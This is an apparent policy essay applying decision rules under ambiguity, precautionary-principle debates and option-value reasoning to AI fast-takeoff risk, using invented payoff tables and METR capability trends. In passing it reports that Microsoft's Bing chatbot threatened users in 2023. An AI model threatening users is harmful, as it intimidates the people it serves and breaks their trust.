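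**Maxmin expected utility**, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published in 1989, is a rule for decisions under ambiguity. It judges each policy by its lowest expected payoff across all the probability assignments that the evidence leaves open. This explains why many people prefer Ellsberg's 50–50 urn to the unknown one. If the unknown urn's chance of yielding red could be anything from 40% to 60%, a bet that pays $100 on red is worth $40 at worst, and so is the same bet on black. Either bet on the 50–50 urn is worth $50.

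Suppose the evidence puts the probability of a fast takeoff between 1% and 20%, and the remaining probability is split equally between a plateau and gradual progress. All three policies do worst at 20%, where continuing is worth −124, preparing 51 and pausing 32, so the rule selects preparing. If the range extended to 70%, the worst results would be about −56 for preparing and −51 for pausing, so the rule would select pausing by a small margin. With a range from zero to 100%, the rule selects the same policy as maximin. The choice therefore depends on the upper end of the range, which gives whoever sets it a lot of influence over the result.

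**Robust decision making** is a procedure that Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in 2003. Analysts use a computer to generate hundreds or thousands of plausible futures by varying whatever the parties dispute. They test each policy in every future and look for one that does acceptably in most of them. They then search for the conditions in which that policy fails, revise it to cover those failures and repeat the test. At the end they have a policy and a list of its weak points, which people can discuss without agreeing on how likely each future is.

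The principle of insufficient reason gives every possibility the same probability when there is no evidence that one is more likely than another. With one-third for each world in the table, preparing is worth 22, pausing 10 and continuing −270. Sunstein calls the principle essentially arbitrary, and here the best choice does depend on how we divide the worlds. If we split fast takeoff into three versions with the same payoffs, there are five worlds, and takeoff's probability rises from 33% to 60% without any new evidence. Pausing then comes out slightly ahead.

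### How well preparation works

The disagreement between these rules matters less if one policy is best over a wide range of probabilities. If a plateau and gradual progress are again equally likely without a takeoff, the average payoff in that case is 95 for continuing, 93.5 for preparing and 65 for pausing. Preparing then has the highest expected value when the probability of takeoff is between about 0.2% and 59%, with continuing better below that range and pausing better above it. So a sceptic who puts the probability at 1% and a worried researcher who puts it at 50% should both prepare.

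That agreement depends heavily on the figure of −120, the payoff if society has prepared and a takeoff comes anyway. The next table changes only that figure:

| Payoff of preparing in a fast takeoff | Probabilities of takeoff at which preparing is best | Choice under minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| −120 | 0.2% to 59% | Prepare |
| −200 | 0.2% to 22% | Pause |
| −300 | 0.2% to 12% | Pause |
| −600 | 0.4% to 5% | Pause |

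If preparing has a payoff of −600 in a takeoff, it still prevents close to half of the damage that continuing would cause, but pausing is better once a takeoff is more than about 5% likely. Someone who puts the probability at 10% should therefore prepare if preparation works well and pause if it works badly, so the effectiveness of preparation can matter more than the odds of takeoff.

It is also easier to study. A government can hire people to attack a hardened network, or it can rehearse its response to an AI emergency, without forecasting when AI will automate its own research. Such tests can't reproduce a real takeoff, in which the attacker might be far more capable than any tester. But a defence that fails against today's systems would be good evidence that the true figure is closer to −600 than to −120.

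The same doubt applies to pausing. The payoff of −100 assumes that a pause removes most of the damage, but pauses can backfire. If pausing also yielded −600 in a takeoff, and preparing still yielded −120, preparing would be better than pausing in every world, and no rule discussed here would favour a pause.

### Weak and strong precautionary principles

In law and politics, people usually argue for acting without proof by appealing to the precautionary principle, which has no single wording. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) describes versions ranging from ones no reasonable person could reject to ones that would transform regulation.

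The best-known weak version is in the Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1992. It says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This rules out an excuse for inaction but doesn't oblige anyone to adopt a particular measure. Sunstein considers the weak version a truism, but a useful one. In a 1998 survey, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that we shouldn't take costly steps until we are sure that global warming is really a problem.

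Strong versions of the precautionary principle call for action. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, says that precautionary measures should follow when an activity raises threats of harm, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity. A European conference on the seas went further, saying that "even a small amount of doubt" about safety is sufficient to stop an activity if the worst case is serious enough.

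Between these extremes, Sunstein suggests matching the strength of the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify more research, stronger evidence might justify public disclosure of the risk, and still stronger evidence might justify regulation. The ranking of AI precautions from disclosure to a moratorium fits that approach well.

According to Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, any version of the precautionary principle that recommends action needs three things: a harm serious enough to avoid, enough evidence to take that harm seriously, and a remedy with some prospect of reducing it. Of the five claims in the case for precautions against fast takeoff, the first four concern the evidence, and the fifth covers the harm and the remedy.

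### Caring little about what is given up

Gardiner (2004) proposes three conditions under which a strong version of the precautionary principle is reasonable, borrowed from John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice. The decision-makers lack reliable probabilities, they care little about the gains they would give up, and the alternatives could have unacceptable outcomes. A later essay by Gardiner adds that the bad outcomes must be realistic. He gives the example of choosing between an option that might bring you $100 or get you shot and one that might bring you $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the probabilities, it is plainly sensible to give up a possible extra $50 to avoid the risk of being shot.

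Gardiner thinks that climate change meets the conditions. He had estimates that stabilising emissions would cost about 2% of world production. The economist Thomas Schelling had calculated that a permanent loss of that size would delay a doubling of American income per person from 2060 to 2062. Sunstein disagrees that anyone can care so little about the cost, since more expensive energy would also cause unemployment and poverty.

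For fast takeoff, it is easy to defend the claims that reliable probabilities are missing and that some outcomes would be unacceptable. The condition that society cares little about the gains it gives up is harder to defend, and whether it holds depends on the precaution. A society could well care little about the small gains it gives up by preparing, but it would be strange to care so little about the medical advances that a long pause might delay.

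Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. When a precaution that sacrifices little is sure to prevent a catastrophe, many rules that normally conflict with maximin agree with it, so the case gives no guidance about harder ones. In the invented table, for example, if continuing and preparing are the only options, maximin and minimax regret both favour preparing, as does expected value at almost any probability of takeoff. Adding a pause as an option makes the rules disagree. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further and argues that a varied set of practices, such as those used in navigation, matches our intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's rule does.

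Another objection, from economists, is that only someone with infinite risk aversion would follow maximin. Sunstein replies that this assumes probabilities the decision-maker doesn't have. It would be absurd to consider only the worst case if we knew it had a one-in-a-million chance, but maximin is meant for cases where we don't know the probability. He accepts the objection when people can at least say that the probability is small. People can usually set some bounds on it, so the objection limits maximin more than his reply suggests.

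Sunstein proposes asking how much worse the worst case is under one policy than under another, and what people lose by avoiding it. Answering these questions takes only a rough sense of how much better or worse each outcome is. In the invented table, preparing improves the worst case by 880 points compared with continuing and loses at most 5 points in the other cases, which is a very good trade. Moving from preparing to pausing improves the worst case by only another 20 points and loses 35 in a plateau or 22 under gradual progress. Maximin favors a pause because of those 20 points, while Sunstein's approach suggests stopping at preparation.

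They also guard against a practical problem. A society that used maximin for every danger of unknown probability might spend its whole budget on one and have nothing left for a lesser disaster with a 90% chance of happening. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, but finds it attractive under certain conditions, including that the worst cases are very bad and not improbable.

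### Precautions that carry their own dangers

The most influential objection to the strong principle is Sunstein's 2003 argument that it "leads in no direction at all". Regulation, inaction and everything in between can cause harm, so a rule against any step that might do serious harm forbids every step. Banning genetically modified crops, for example, removes a possible danger to health and the environment but might deprive very poor people of cheap food. The principle seems to give guidance only because its users overlook some of the dangers. Sunstein attributes this partly to loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing something more than missing an equal gain, and partly to a belief that nature is benign.

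In the case of fast takeoff, a strong precautionary principle would forbid training the next frontier model, because nobody can show that it is safe. The principle would also forbid a moratorium, because a pause could backfire and nobody can show that it won't.

Defenders have offered several replies. Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, says that the principle shifts the burden of proof, so that firms have to study the dangers of their products before harm occurs, and that it doesn't demand the elimination of all risk or ignore trade-offs. This is a good reason to make AI companies test their models, but it helps less when the tests are inconclusive, because a regulator still has to choose between two risky courses. The paper *The precautionary principle* treats the principle as guidance on framing a decision. On this view, people should include uncertain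 outcomes and compare feasible alternatives, then use standard decision rules to choose. This avoids the contradiction but makes the principle much less distinctive.

Setting a minimum standard of evidence doesn't solve the problem either, as Steel points out, because the evidence that a precaution is dangerous may meet the same standard. He proposes making precautions proportional to the threat, and he defines proportionality by two tests. **Consistency** means that the version of the precautionary principle used to justify a precaution must not also count against it. **Efficiency** means choosing the least costly precaution that passes the consistency test.

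One version of the precautionary principle prohibits any activity that some scientific evidence indicates could cause a global catastrophe. Applied to frontier AI, it would support a worldwide ban. But if there is equally good evidence that enforcing the ban could start a major war, the same version also prohibits the ban, so the ban fails the consistency test. Hardening hospital networks passes because nobody has evidence that it could cause a global catastrophe. If the evidence about war were much weaker than the evidence about AI, a version with a stricter standard of evidence might consistently support the ban, but the ban would still have to cost less than any other precaution that passed.

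Steel also requires that uncertainty not become a reason for endless delay. Without this requirement, anyone could defeat a precaution by imagining some way for it to go wrong. Under his tests, the argument therefore depends on the evidence on both sides. The tests don't give a formula for weighing a likely small harm from a precaution against an unlikely large harm from AI, so they won't settle disagreements about that.

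### Peterson's proof and the cost of absolute priority

The philosopher Martin Peterson attacked the principle more formally in 2006. He proved that a few modest requirements on rational choice are incompatible with a version that tells us always to prefer the option less likely to be fatal, when the fatal outcomes are equally bad.

One of these requirements is enough to show the difficulty. It says that if an option's non-fatal outcomes become somewhat worse, some reduction in the chance of the fatal outcome would exactly make up for that. Under Peterson's version of the principle, however, any reduction at all makes the option better overall, so no reduction can exactly make up for the loss, and the principle contradicts the requirement. In practice, following the principle would mean impoverishing everyone to lower the chance of extinction from 1 in a million to 0.99 in a million.

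Defenders can avoid the contradiction by no longer giving the fatal outcome absolute priority. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, shows one way to do this, which gives worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would but still gives better outcomes some weight. In her example, someone chooses between law school, with a 99% chance of a career worth 1, and music school, with a 10% chance of a career worth 10. Failure is worth 0 in both cases. Music is slightly better by expected value, at 1 compared with 0.99 for law. A cautious person might instead weight the better outcome by the square of its probability, which makes law worth 0.98 and music only 0.1.

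In the invented table, pausing becomes better than preparing when the probability of a takeoff reaches 59%. Applying the same squaring lowers that threshold to about 37%. If preparing yields −600 in a takeoff, squaring lowers the threshold from about 5% to 3%. So caution matters, but with these numbers, how well preparation works matters much more.

Buchak also argues that when we choose for people whose attitudes to risk we don't know, we should assume that they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. This supports costly climate policy for the sake of future generations, even if the chance of disaster is fairly small. The argument also applies to a fast takeoff, which would affect people who had no say in it. Differences in caution matter most in gambles taken only once, as a takeoff would be, because the results of repeated gambles average out.

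Her method answers Peterson, but it still requires probabilities, so it doesn't solve the problem of ambiguity. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates the two reasons for caution. Someone may be pessimistic because they can't tell what the probabilities are, or they may know the probabilities and still give bad outcomes extra weight. Better evidence about AI would weaken only the first reason.

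### Which catastrophes are realistic enough to count

Every plausible version of the principle has to exclude far-fetched dangers. Hopster does this by setting a minimum standard of evidence, below which a threat justifies no precaution, however large the catastrophe would be. Once a threat meets that standard, a greater catastrophe needs less evidence to justify a given precaution. His example of a threat that fails the standard is the fear that 5G phone networks cause terrible illness, which has no credible scientific basis. The standard also blocks Pascal's mugging, since a stranger can't meet it by naming a larger reward.

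Hopster accepts that no one can judge a threat realistic while claiming to know nothing about its probability. If there is evidence for a threat, it has some probability, however vague, so he takes Gardiner's condition to mean that the probabilities are unclear rather than absent. That reading makes maximin harder to justify for fast takeoff and makes rules that use a range of probabilities more suitable.

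Peterson also objects that the principle makes everything depend on where the minimum lies. A threat just above it might trigger a drastic response while one just below it triggers none. Hopster replies that evidence still counts above the minimum, and that a vague boundary can have clear cases on either side. The reply works best when precautions come in degrees. If the only choice were between a total ban and doing nothing, a tiny change in the evidence could still reverse the decision.

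Carter and Peterson raise a puzzle about unreliable estimates. Suppose a model gives a catastrophe an 18% probability, but the model may be wrong. If we multiply 18% by our confidence in the model, more doubt about the model leads to less precaution. They think this is backwards, because if the model is wrong, things might be worse than it indicates. Hopster answers that multiplying is correct as long as we fix the outcome in advance as the worst that could realistically happen, because doubt about the evidence for that outcome then makes it less credible.

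However, this is right only if the catastrophe couldn't happen in a way the model leaves out. Suppose a model of AI research gives a 0.1% probability of a fast takeoff, and we have 60% confidence in the model. If the model is wrong, other considerations suggest 5%. The overall probability is 0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 5%, or about 2.1%. That is about twenty times the model's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. If the model's figure had been 18%, the same doubts would have lowered the estimate to about 13%. Uncertainty about a model should move us towards whatever we would believe without it, which can mean more precaution or less.

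Fast takeoff looks more like ice sheet collapse than the 5G scare, because researchers have published explicit models of it and can say which assumptions drive the results. But the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, dismissed the dangers that a proposed Californian AI safety law was meant to address as "speculative fiction". That is a claim about the minimum evidence needed to justify precautions, and opponents who make it should say what evidence would be enough.

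Even an agreed minimum may be hard to apply, because if an estimate's margin of error extends to both sides of it, we can't tell whether the precaution is due. McClelland (2026) discusses this problem in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, where the decision is when to protect AI systems that might be able to suffer. He suggests replacing a question that research can't settle with one that it can. For takeoff, a good replacement is the question of whether preparation works.

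### The principle in AI law and policy

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because of the danger of human extinction. It first argues that the precautionary principle extends beyond the environment. A World Trade Organization agreement lets members adopt provisional health measures when the scientific evidence is insufficient, and a European Union court has applied the principle to health and consumer safety. The paper then argues that the alarm among leading AI researchers is enough to establish a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Finally, it argues that states must act on such threats. An international tribunal on the law of the sea has held that a state's duty of care applies wherever there are "plausible indications of potential risks", and the paper links this to the duty to protect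 life under human rights law.

Each step has opponents, several of whom are cited by proponents of the argument. A WTO panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law. One legal scholar thinks the principle covers only the environment in general international law. The International Court of Justice held in 2010 that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof under the treaty before it. On a more modest reading, the principle permits states to restrict AI but does not require them to, which could still help a government defend its restrictions against a trade complaint.

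A duty to act would also leave open which action to take. The rulings that Druzin and colleagues rely on concern matters such as assessing risks, informing the public and exchanging information with other states, which are much closer to disclosure than to a moratorium. Druzin and colleagues go further, arguing that companies should fully understand the possible adverse effects of AI products before selling them. But they acknowledge that this shift in the burden of proof does not yet have enough international support.

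The legal scholar John McGinnis makes the opposing case in an essay that Druzin and colleagues quote. He thinks there is "an overwhelming case against the current regulation of AI for existential risks". He argues that the benefits of AI are substantial and certain, while experts do not agree that the danger exists. Because regulation would slow progress, he thinks governments should postpone it until they know more.

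McGinnis's argument is strongest against a pause, which gives up large benefits if no takeoff happens. It is much weaker against preparation that gives up little. In the invented table, continuing is better than preparing only if the probability of takeoff is below about 0.2%, and a lack of expert consensus doesn't show that it is anywhere near that low. Waiting also makes sense only if the missing knowledge will arrive in time to be used.

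## Acting now or waiting for better evidence

Waiting for better evidence makes sense if the evidence could change the decision and will arrive in time to do so. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out how much waiting is worth when one of the options is irreversible.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains the idea with a tract of land. The owner can develop the land now, or preserve it and decide again later. Development is permanent, and the owner won't know the future value of each use until the second decision. Analysts often replace these unknown values with their averages and compare the two options today. This undervalues preservation, because an owner who preserves the land now can still develop it later, with better information.

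The same reasoning applies to an AI system that might start a takeoff. In this invented example, the system has a 20% chance of proving disastrous, and nobody can withdraw it after launch:

| Choice | First year | Later, if safe (80%) | Later, if disastrous (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 10 | 100 | −300 | 30 |
| Launch in a year, whatever happens | 0 | 100 | −300 | 20 |
| Study for a year, launch only if safe | 0 | 100 | 0 | 80 |
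| Never launch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Launching now is better than never launching. But waiting is worth 80 if a year of study would settle whether the system is safe, and only 20 if it would teach us nothing. The difference of 60 comes from the chance to learn, and economists call it the option value, or quasi-option value, of waiting.

Real evidence is less reliable. If the study gives the right answer 75% of the time, waiting is worth 45, which is still better than launching now. At 60% it is worth only 24, and launching now is better. The break-even point is about 64%.

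Waiting also helps only if the developer can still prevent the harm once the study is finished. Suppose that the study is 75% reliable and that another developer might launch an equally dangerous system during the year. If the chance of that launch is 60% or more, waiting is no better than launching now. This is one reason to doubt that companies will wait voluntarily. Gollier and Treich (2003) conclude in *Decision-Making Under Scientific Uncertainty* that precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy.

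If development is the only way to learn something, there is a stronger case for doing some of it. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, give the example of oil off the California coast, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough to sell. They think such cases are uncommon in environmental decisions, because biologists can study a forest's plants without anyone cutting it down.

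AI is more like the oil field, since researchers can't test a model that doesn't exist. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) therefore model learning both from scaling a technology up and from letting time pass. They judge that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught us a great deal. The absence of harm supports that view less than the learning does, since a gamble with a 10% chance of disaster usually turns out well.

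Their own proposal is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator caps how far a developer may scale up in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. They prove that this gives society the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know how much the developer is learning or how far the developer's interests differ from the public's. A developer that chooses to go slower than the cap does no harm, because it preserves the option to stop, which society values at least as much as the developer does. The proof assumes that the regulator can enforce the cap, and it doesn't determine how high the cap should be.

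### Precautions can be irreversible too

A takeoff might be impossible to reverse, which favours acting early. But precautions can also do lasting harm. A licensing system may survive long after the fear behind it has faded, and nobody can recover the time lost when a pause delays medical progress. The same conflict arises in climate policy, where the OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes two irreversible losses, the warming and the money spent on preventing it. The economist Charles Sims reports that in environmental policy the irreversible spending often has the larger effect.

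Suppose there is a 10% chance that a harmful takeoff is coming. A rule would avert 200 units of harm if it were in force when the takeoff began. It costs 5 in its first year and 25 over the years after that. If we learn after a year whether the takeoff is coming, the average results are:

| Policy | Average result |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 |
| Adopt the rule permanently | −10 |
| Adopt it now, but keep it after a year only if a takeoff is coming | 12.5 |
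| Wait, then adopt it only if a takeoff is coming | 17.5 × the chance that the evidence arrives before the takeoff |

At the same 10%, a temporary rule is worthwhile, but a permanent one is worse than no rule. Waiting is better than the temporary rule only if the chance that the evidence arrives first is at least 71%. If that chance is 50%, waiting is worth 8.75.

Critics of AI regulation can reasonably reply that temporary rules tend to become permanent. In this example, the temporary rule is worse than doing nothing if there is more than a 56% chance that legislators will keep it when no takeoff is coming. Making the rule expire unless they vote to renew it would lower that chance, and so would writing it so that it doesn't create an industry with an interest in keeping it.

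### When the prospect of learning calls for less prevention

*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) shows that expecting to learn more about a danger isn't always a reason to be more careful in the meantime, even for a cautious society.

They consider a product that may turn out to be toxic. Society uses an amount c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second, and tries to maximise

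u(c₁) + E[v(c₂ − x(δc₁ + c₂))]

Here u and v are the welfare people get from consumption in the two periods, and E is the average over what might happen. Each unit of the product does an unknown amount of damage, x, and δ is the fraction of the first period's use that is still toxic in the second. Society learns something about x before it chooses c₂. The question is whether better information in the second period should make c₁ smaller.

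The prospect of better information has two opposing effects on how much of the product society uses now. Society will be able to match its later use more closely to the danger, so it expects to be better off and worries less about using the product now. But its later use will also depend more on what it learns, which makes the future less predictable. People who save more when their future is uncertain are called prudent, and a prudent society will respond to this uncertainty by cutting back now. Gollier and colleagues prove that better information reduces early use only if prudence (−v‴/v″) is more than twice risk aversion (−v″/v′).

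In the standard case, where people's aversion to risking a given share of their wealth stays the same as they get richer, the condition is that γ is below 1. This is the same γ that Jones uses for how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Second-period welfare is K × w^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where w is the wealth society carries into that period and K depends on the quality of the information. Better information always raises average welfare. When γ is below 1, welfare is positive, so better information raises K and makes each unit of wealth carried forward more valuable. When γ is above 1, welfare is negative, so better information lowers K, and there is less reason to hold back in the first period. At exactly 1, the two effects cancel.

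In the numerical example with γ at 0.5, better information cuts early use from 10 to 4. If society also can't remove toxins it has already released, early use falls below 2. With γ at 2, better information increases early use as long as the damage can be offset later. If the damage can't be offset, better information can either increase or reduce early use.

Published estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, so the theory doesn't settle how we should respond to the prospect of learning. At the values between 1 and 3 that Jones uses, expecting to learn more is not in itself a reason for extra prevention, so the case for it has to come from irreversibility. A takeoff is probably more irreversible than a slowly accumulating poison, because it might leave no second period in which to cut back. But irreversible controls are a reason to wait. Gollier and colleagues cite work by Charles Kolstad in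 which early precaution is no longer the best policy once society cannot relax its controls.

### Evidence that arrives too late

METR has estimated that the length of task AI models can complete with a 50% success rate doubled every 7 months in one period and every 3.6 months in another. If a legislature takes 18 months to pass a law, that length would grow about 6-fold in the meantime at the slower rate and 32-fold at the faster one. For other delays, the growth factor over t months is 2^(t/D), where D is the doubling time in months.

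Suppose legislators want a law in force by the time models can complete a month of skilled work, or about 160 hours. At the slower rate, they have to start when models can do 27-hour tasks. At the faster one, they have to start at 5 hours, when the evidence for the law will look much weaker. Longer tasks don't translate directly into danger, and neither rate is sure to last, but a legislature that starts only when the danger is clear will be late in both cases. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who takes a full day to say hello, because they act so slowly.

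Research can also go out of date before anyone uses it. In an essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra recalls a randomised trial in which METR found that AI tools from early 2025 seemed to make open-source programmers a little slower. When METR began studying tools from late 2025, the experiment failed because participants were so reluctant to do their normal tasks without AI that they dropped out or changed what they worked on.

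A delay can also be useful if researchers use it to make AI safer, but only if their research works. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that must keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and finish developing its most advanced model within 30 months. Development would take 18 months at full speed. Without any safety research, the risk from the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling, so the company would have to halve it nearly six times. Each halving would take about three months if all the company's computing power went to safety research, for a total of about 17 months. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as this, no schedule could satisfy both limits.

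Gan's figures come from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how much safety a month of research produces. In his model, delay also adds risk, because it prolongs our exposure to dangerous AI systems already in use.

### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a scientific review with contributions from more than 100 experts, calls the general problem the evidence dilemma. AI is improving quickly, but evidence about its risks emerges slowly. One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* summarises the problem by saying that waiting for perfect evidence isn't always possible, and acting without enough evidence is also risky. The review makes no specific policy recommendations, so it leaves governments to decide whether acting too early or acting too late would be worse.

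In a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani and 16 co-authors called for a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policies. California's governor had used similar reasoning when he vetoed a proposed AI safety law, saying that the state's approach must rest on empirical evidence.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding better evidence before acting can prevent that evidence from appearing. Companies decide what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published an account of its cause. Some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory, and there is no record of an unprecedented accident before it happens. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth.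 Industries have also exploited calls for more research. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that poor evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive regulation, but think it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner. Their 15 proposals include government registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, reports on compute use, protection for whistleblowers and mandatory reporting of serious incidents.

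The two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Bommasani and his co-authors also support a registry, testing, monitoring and incident reporting, and a 2025 successor to their article, published in *Science*, argues that policy should speed up the production of evidence. Casper and colleagues mainly object that the 2024 article gave regulators no particular role in producing evidence and set milestones too vague to show when the evidence would be good enough. They also point out that five of its 17 authors had industry ties that the article didn't disclose. Those ties are a good reason to read the article carefully, but they don't refute its argument.

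Option value is a reason to adopt process rules, because they are cheap, fairly easy to repeal and likely to produce the evidence sooner. In the temporary rule example, suppose mandatory reporting raised the chance of getting the evidence in time from 50% to 80%. Before subtracting the cost of reporting, waiting would then be worth 14 instead of 8.75, slightly more than adopting the temporary rule now. People who oppose stricter regulation therefore also have a reason to support disclosure.

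Casper and colleagues understate the downside of such rules, though, when they call it practically negligible. Detailed reports can reveal research secrets to competitors, which is why Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence about the company's pace of research. Process rules may also produce very little evidence about whether AI research will start to accelerate itself, even if they produce plenty about chatbots. To learn about acceleration, regulators would have to ask for measurements of the research inside AI companies.

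### Scientific, legal and Bayesian standards of proof

People who ask for "proof" of a takeoff may have very different standards in mind. A Bayesian decision-maker, who revises probabilities as evidence arrives, acts once the probability of harm exceeds the threshold for the precaution. A civil court usually decides for the side that is more likely to be right. A criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, which has no official number but which the table takes to be 95%. The last two columns give the likelihood ratio that the evidence must have to meet each standard:

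| Standard | Probability needed | Starting from 2% | Starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, for a precaution with a 5% threshold | 5% | 2.6 | 53 |
| Civil court | just over 50% | 49 | 999 |
| Criminal court | 95% | 931 | about 19,000 |

Science has no fixed probability of this kind, but its evidence has to persuade even people who started out very doubtful, so it belongs near the bottom right of the table.

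Criminal courts require strong proof because convicting an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go. The threshold formula follows the same reasoning. Courts also issue temporary orders on less evidence than they need for a final judgment, partly to prevent harm they couldn't undo. A temporary precaution against takeoff resembles those orders more than it resembles a criminal conviction.

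Scientists took about eighty years after Arrhenius's 1896 estimate to reach agreement about global warming. If they reached agreement about AI ten times as fast, it would still take them eight years. S. J. Green, a British American Tobacco scientist who later turned against the industry's campaign of denial, called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

However, we choose Arrhenius as an example because he turned out to be right. Many speculative warnings are wrong, and a government in 1896 could not easily have told his from the others. A sensible response at the time would have been to start measuring carbon dioxide, not to close the coal mines. Cotra worries that if policymakers generally relaxed their scientific standards, the result would more likely be vaccine bans than well-designed AI rules. A safer approach is to keep the scientific standard for what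 counts as an established fact, but allow cheap or reversible precautions on weaker evidence.

She also sees some hope of a faster consensus. People used to debate whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run unsupervised, and now people do all three. Rapid progress gives researchers more to test and shows sooner whose predictions were right. Scientists took decades to agree about tobacco and climate change partly because the harms took decades to develop.

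### Whether an alarm will sound

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of AI safety research, argued against expecting an unmistakable warning before AI becomes dangerous in *There’s No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. When students were alone, 75% responded, but only 10% did when they sat with two actors pretending not to care.

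Isegoria's *What's a fire alarm for?* quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky points out that visible smoke is a more reliable sign of fire than a ringing alarm. People leave when they hear an alarm because everyone else hears it too, so nobody looks foolish for reacting. He thinks no event will do the same for AGI, because people haven't agreed on what would count as a sign that it is near.

The record since 2017 mostly supports him on this. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, creating art and driving cars as proposed signs that AGI was imminent. AI has now managed all of them without causing general alarm. The explainer also gives a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as an example of a possible alarm. AI systems reached that standard in 2025, but the argument about AGI continued.

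Warnings from insiders haven't served as an alarm either. In January 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported Amodei's view that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023, although public discussion had moved on to AI's opportunities. A warning from the head of an AI company is useful evidence, but unlike with a fire alarm, listeners can attribute it to commercial motives, as Karpf does with Amodei's later call for pacing.

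False alarms are a further difficulty. Yudkowsky wrote that important technologies often seem decades away five years before they appear. A commenter on MetaFilter objected that AI had been called ten years away for longer than the commenter had been alive. Both can be true, and people who have heard many premature announcements will discount the accurate one, which makes an agreed alarm even less likely.

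People can act on AI risk without an alarm, meaning a signal that convinces everyone there is an emergency. Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* when there was no consensus about AGI, and legislators proposed AI safety laws. But the lack of an alarm makes it harder to take costly steps that many companies or countries must take together, since each can look at the others and conclude that there is no emergency. Governments could create an alarm by agreeing in advance on which observations would oblige them to act.

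## What the capability trends show and how far they extrapolate

To agree on such observations in advance, governments need measures of AI progress that both sides accept. Researchers mostly use three: the length of the tasks a model can complete, its score on an index that combines many benchmarks, and its pretraining loss. All three are good evidence about claim 1, that the trends continue, but weaker evidence about claim 2, that the gains reach general ability, because each covers only part of the work that AI researchers do.

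### Time horizons

A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and compared 13 AI models with people on 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour, and making a trading simulator run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

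METR pays experts to attempt the tasks and times them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so a task that takes one person two hours and another person eight counts as four hours. An AI agent then tries each task several times, and a program scores the results. Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures, which we can write as:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

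Here p is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon (the task length at which p is 50%), and β measures how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a fifth as long as h, which implies a β of about 0.86. A model with a one-hour horizon would complete 97% of one-minute tasks, 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

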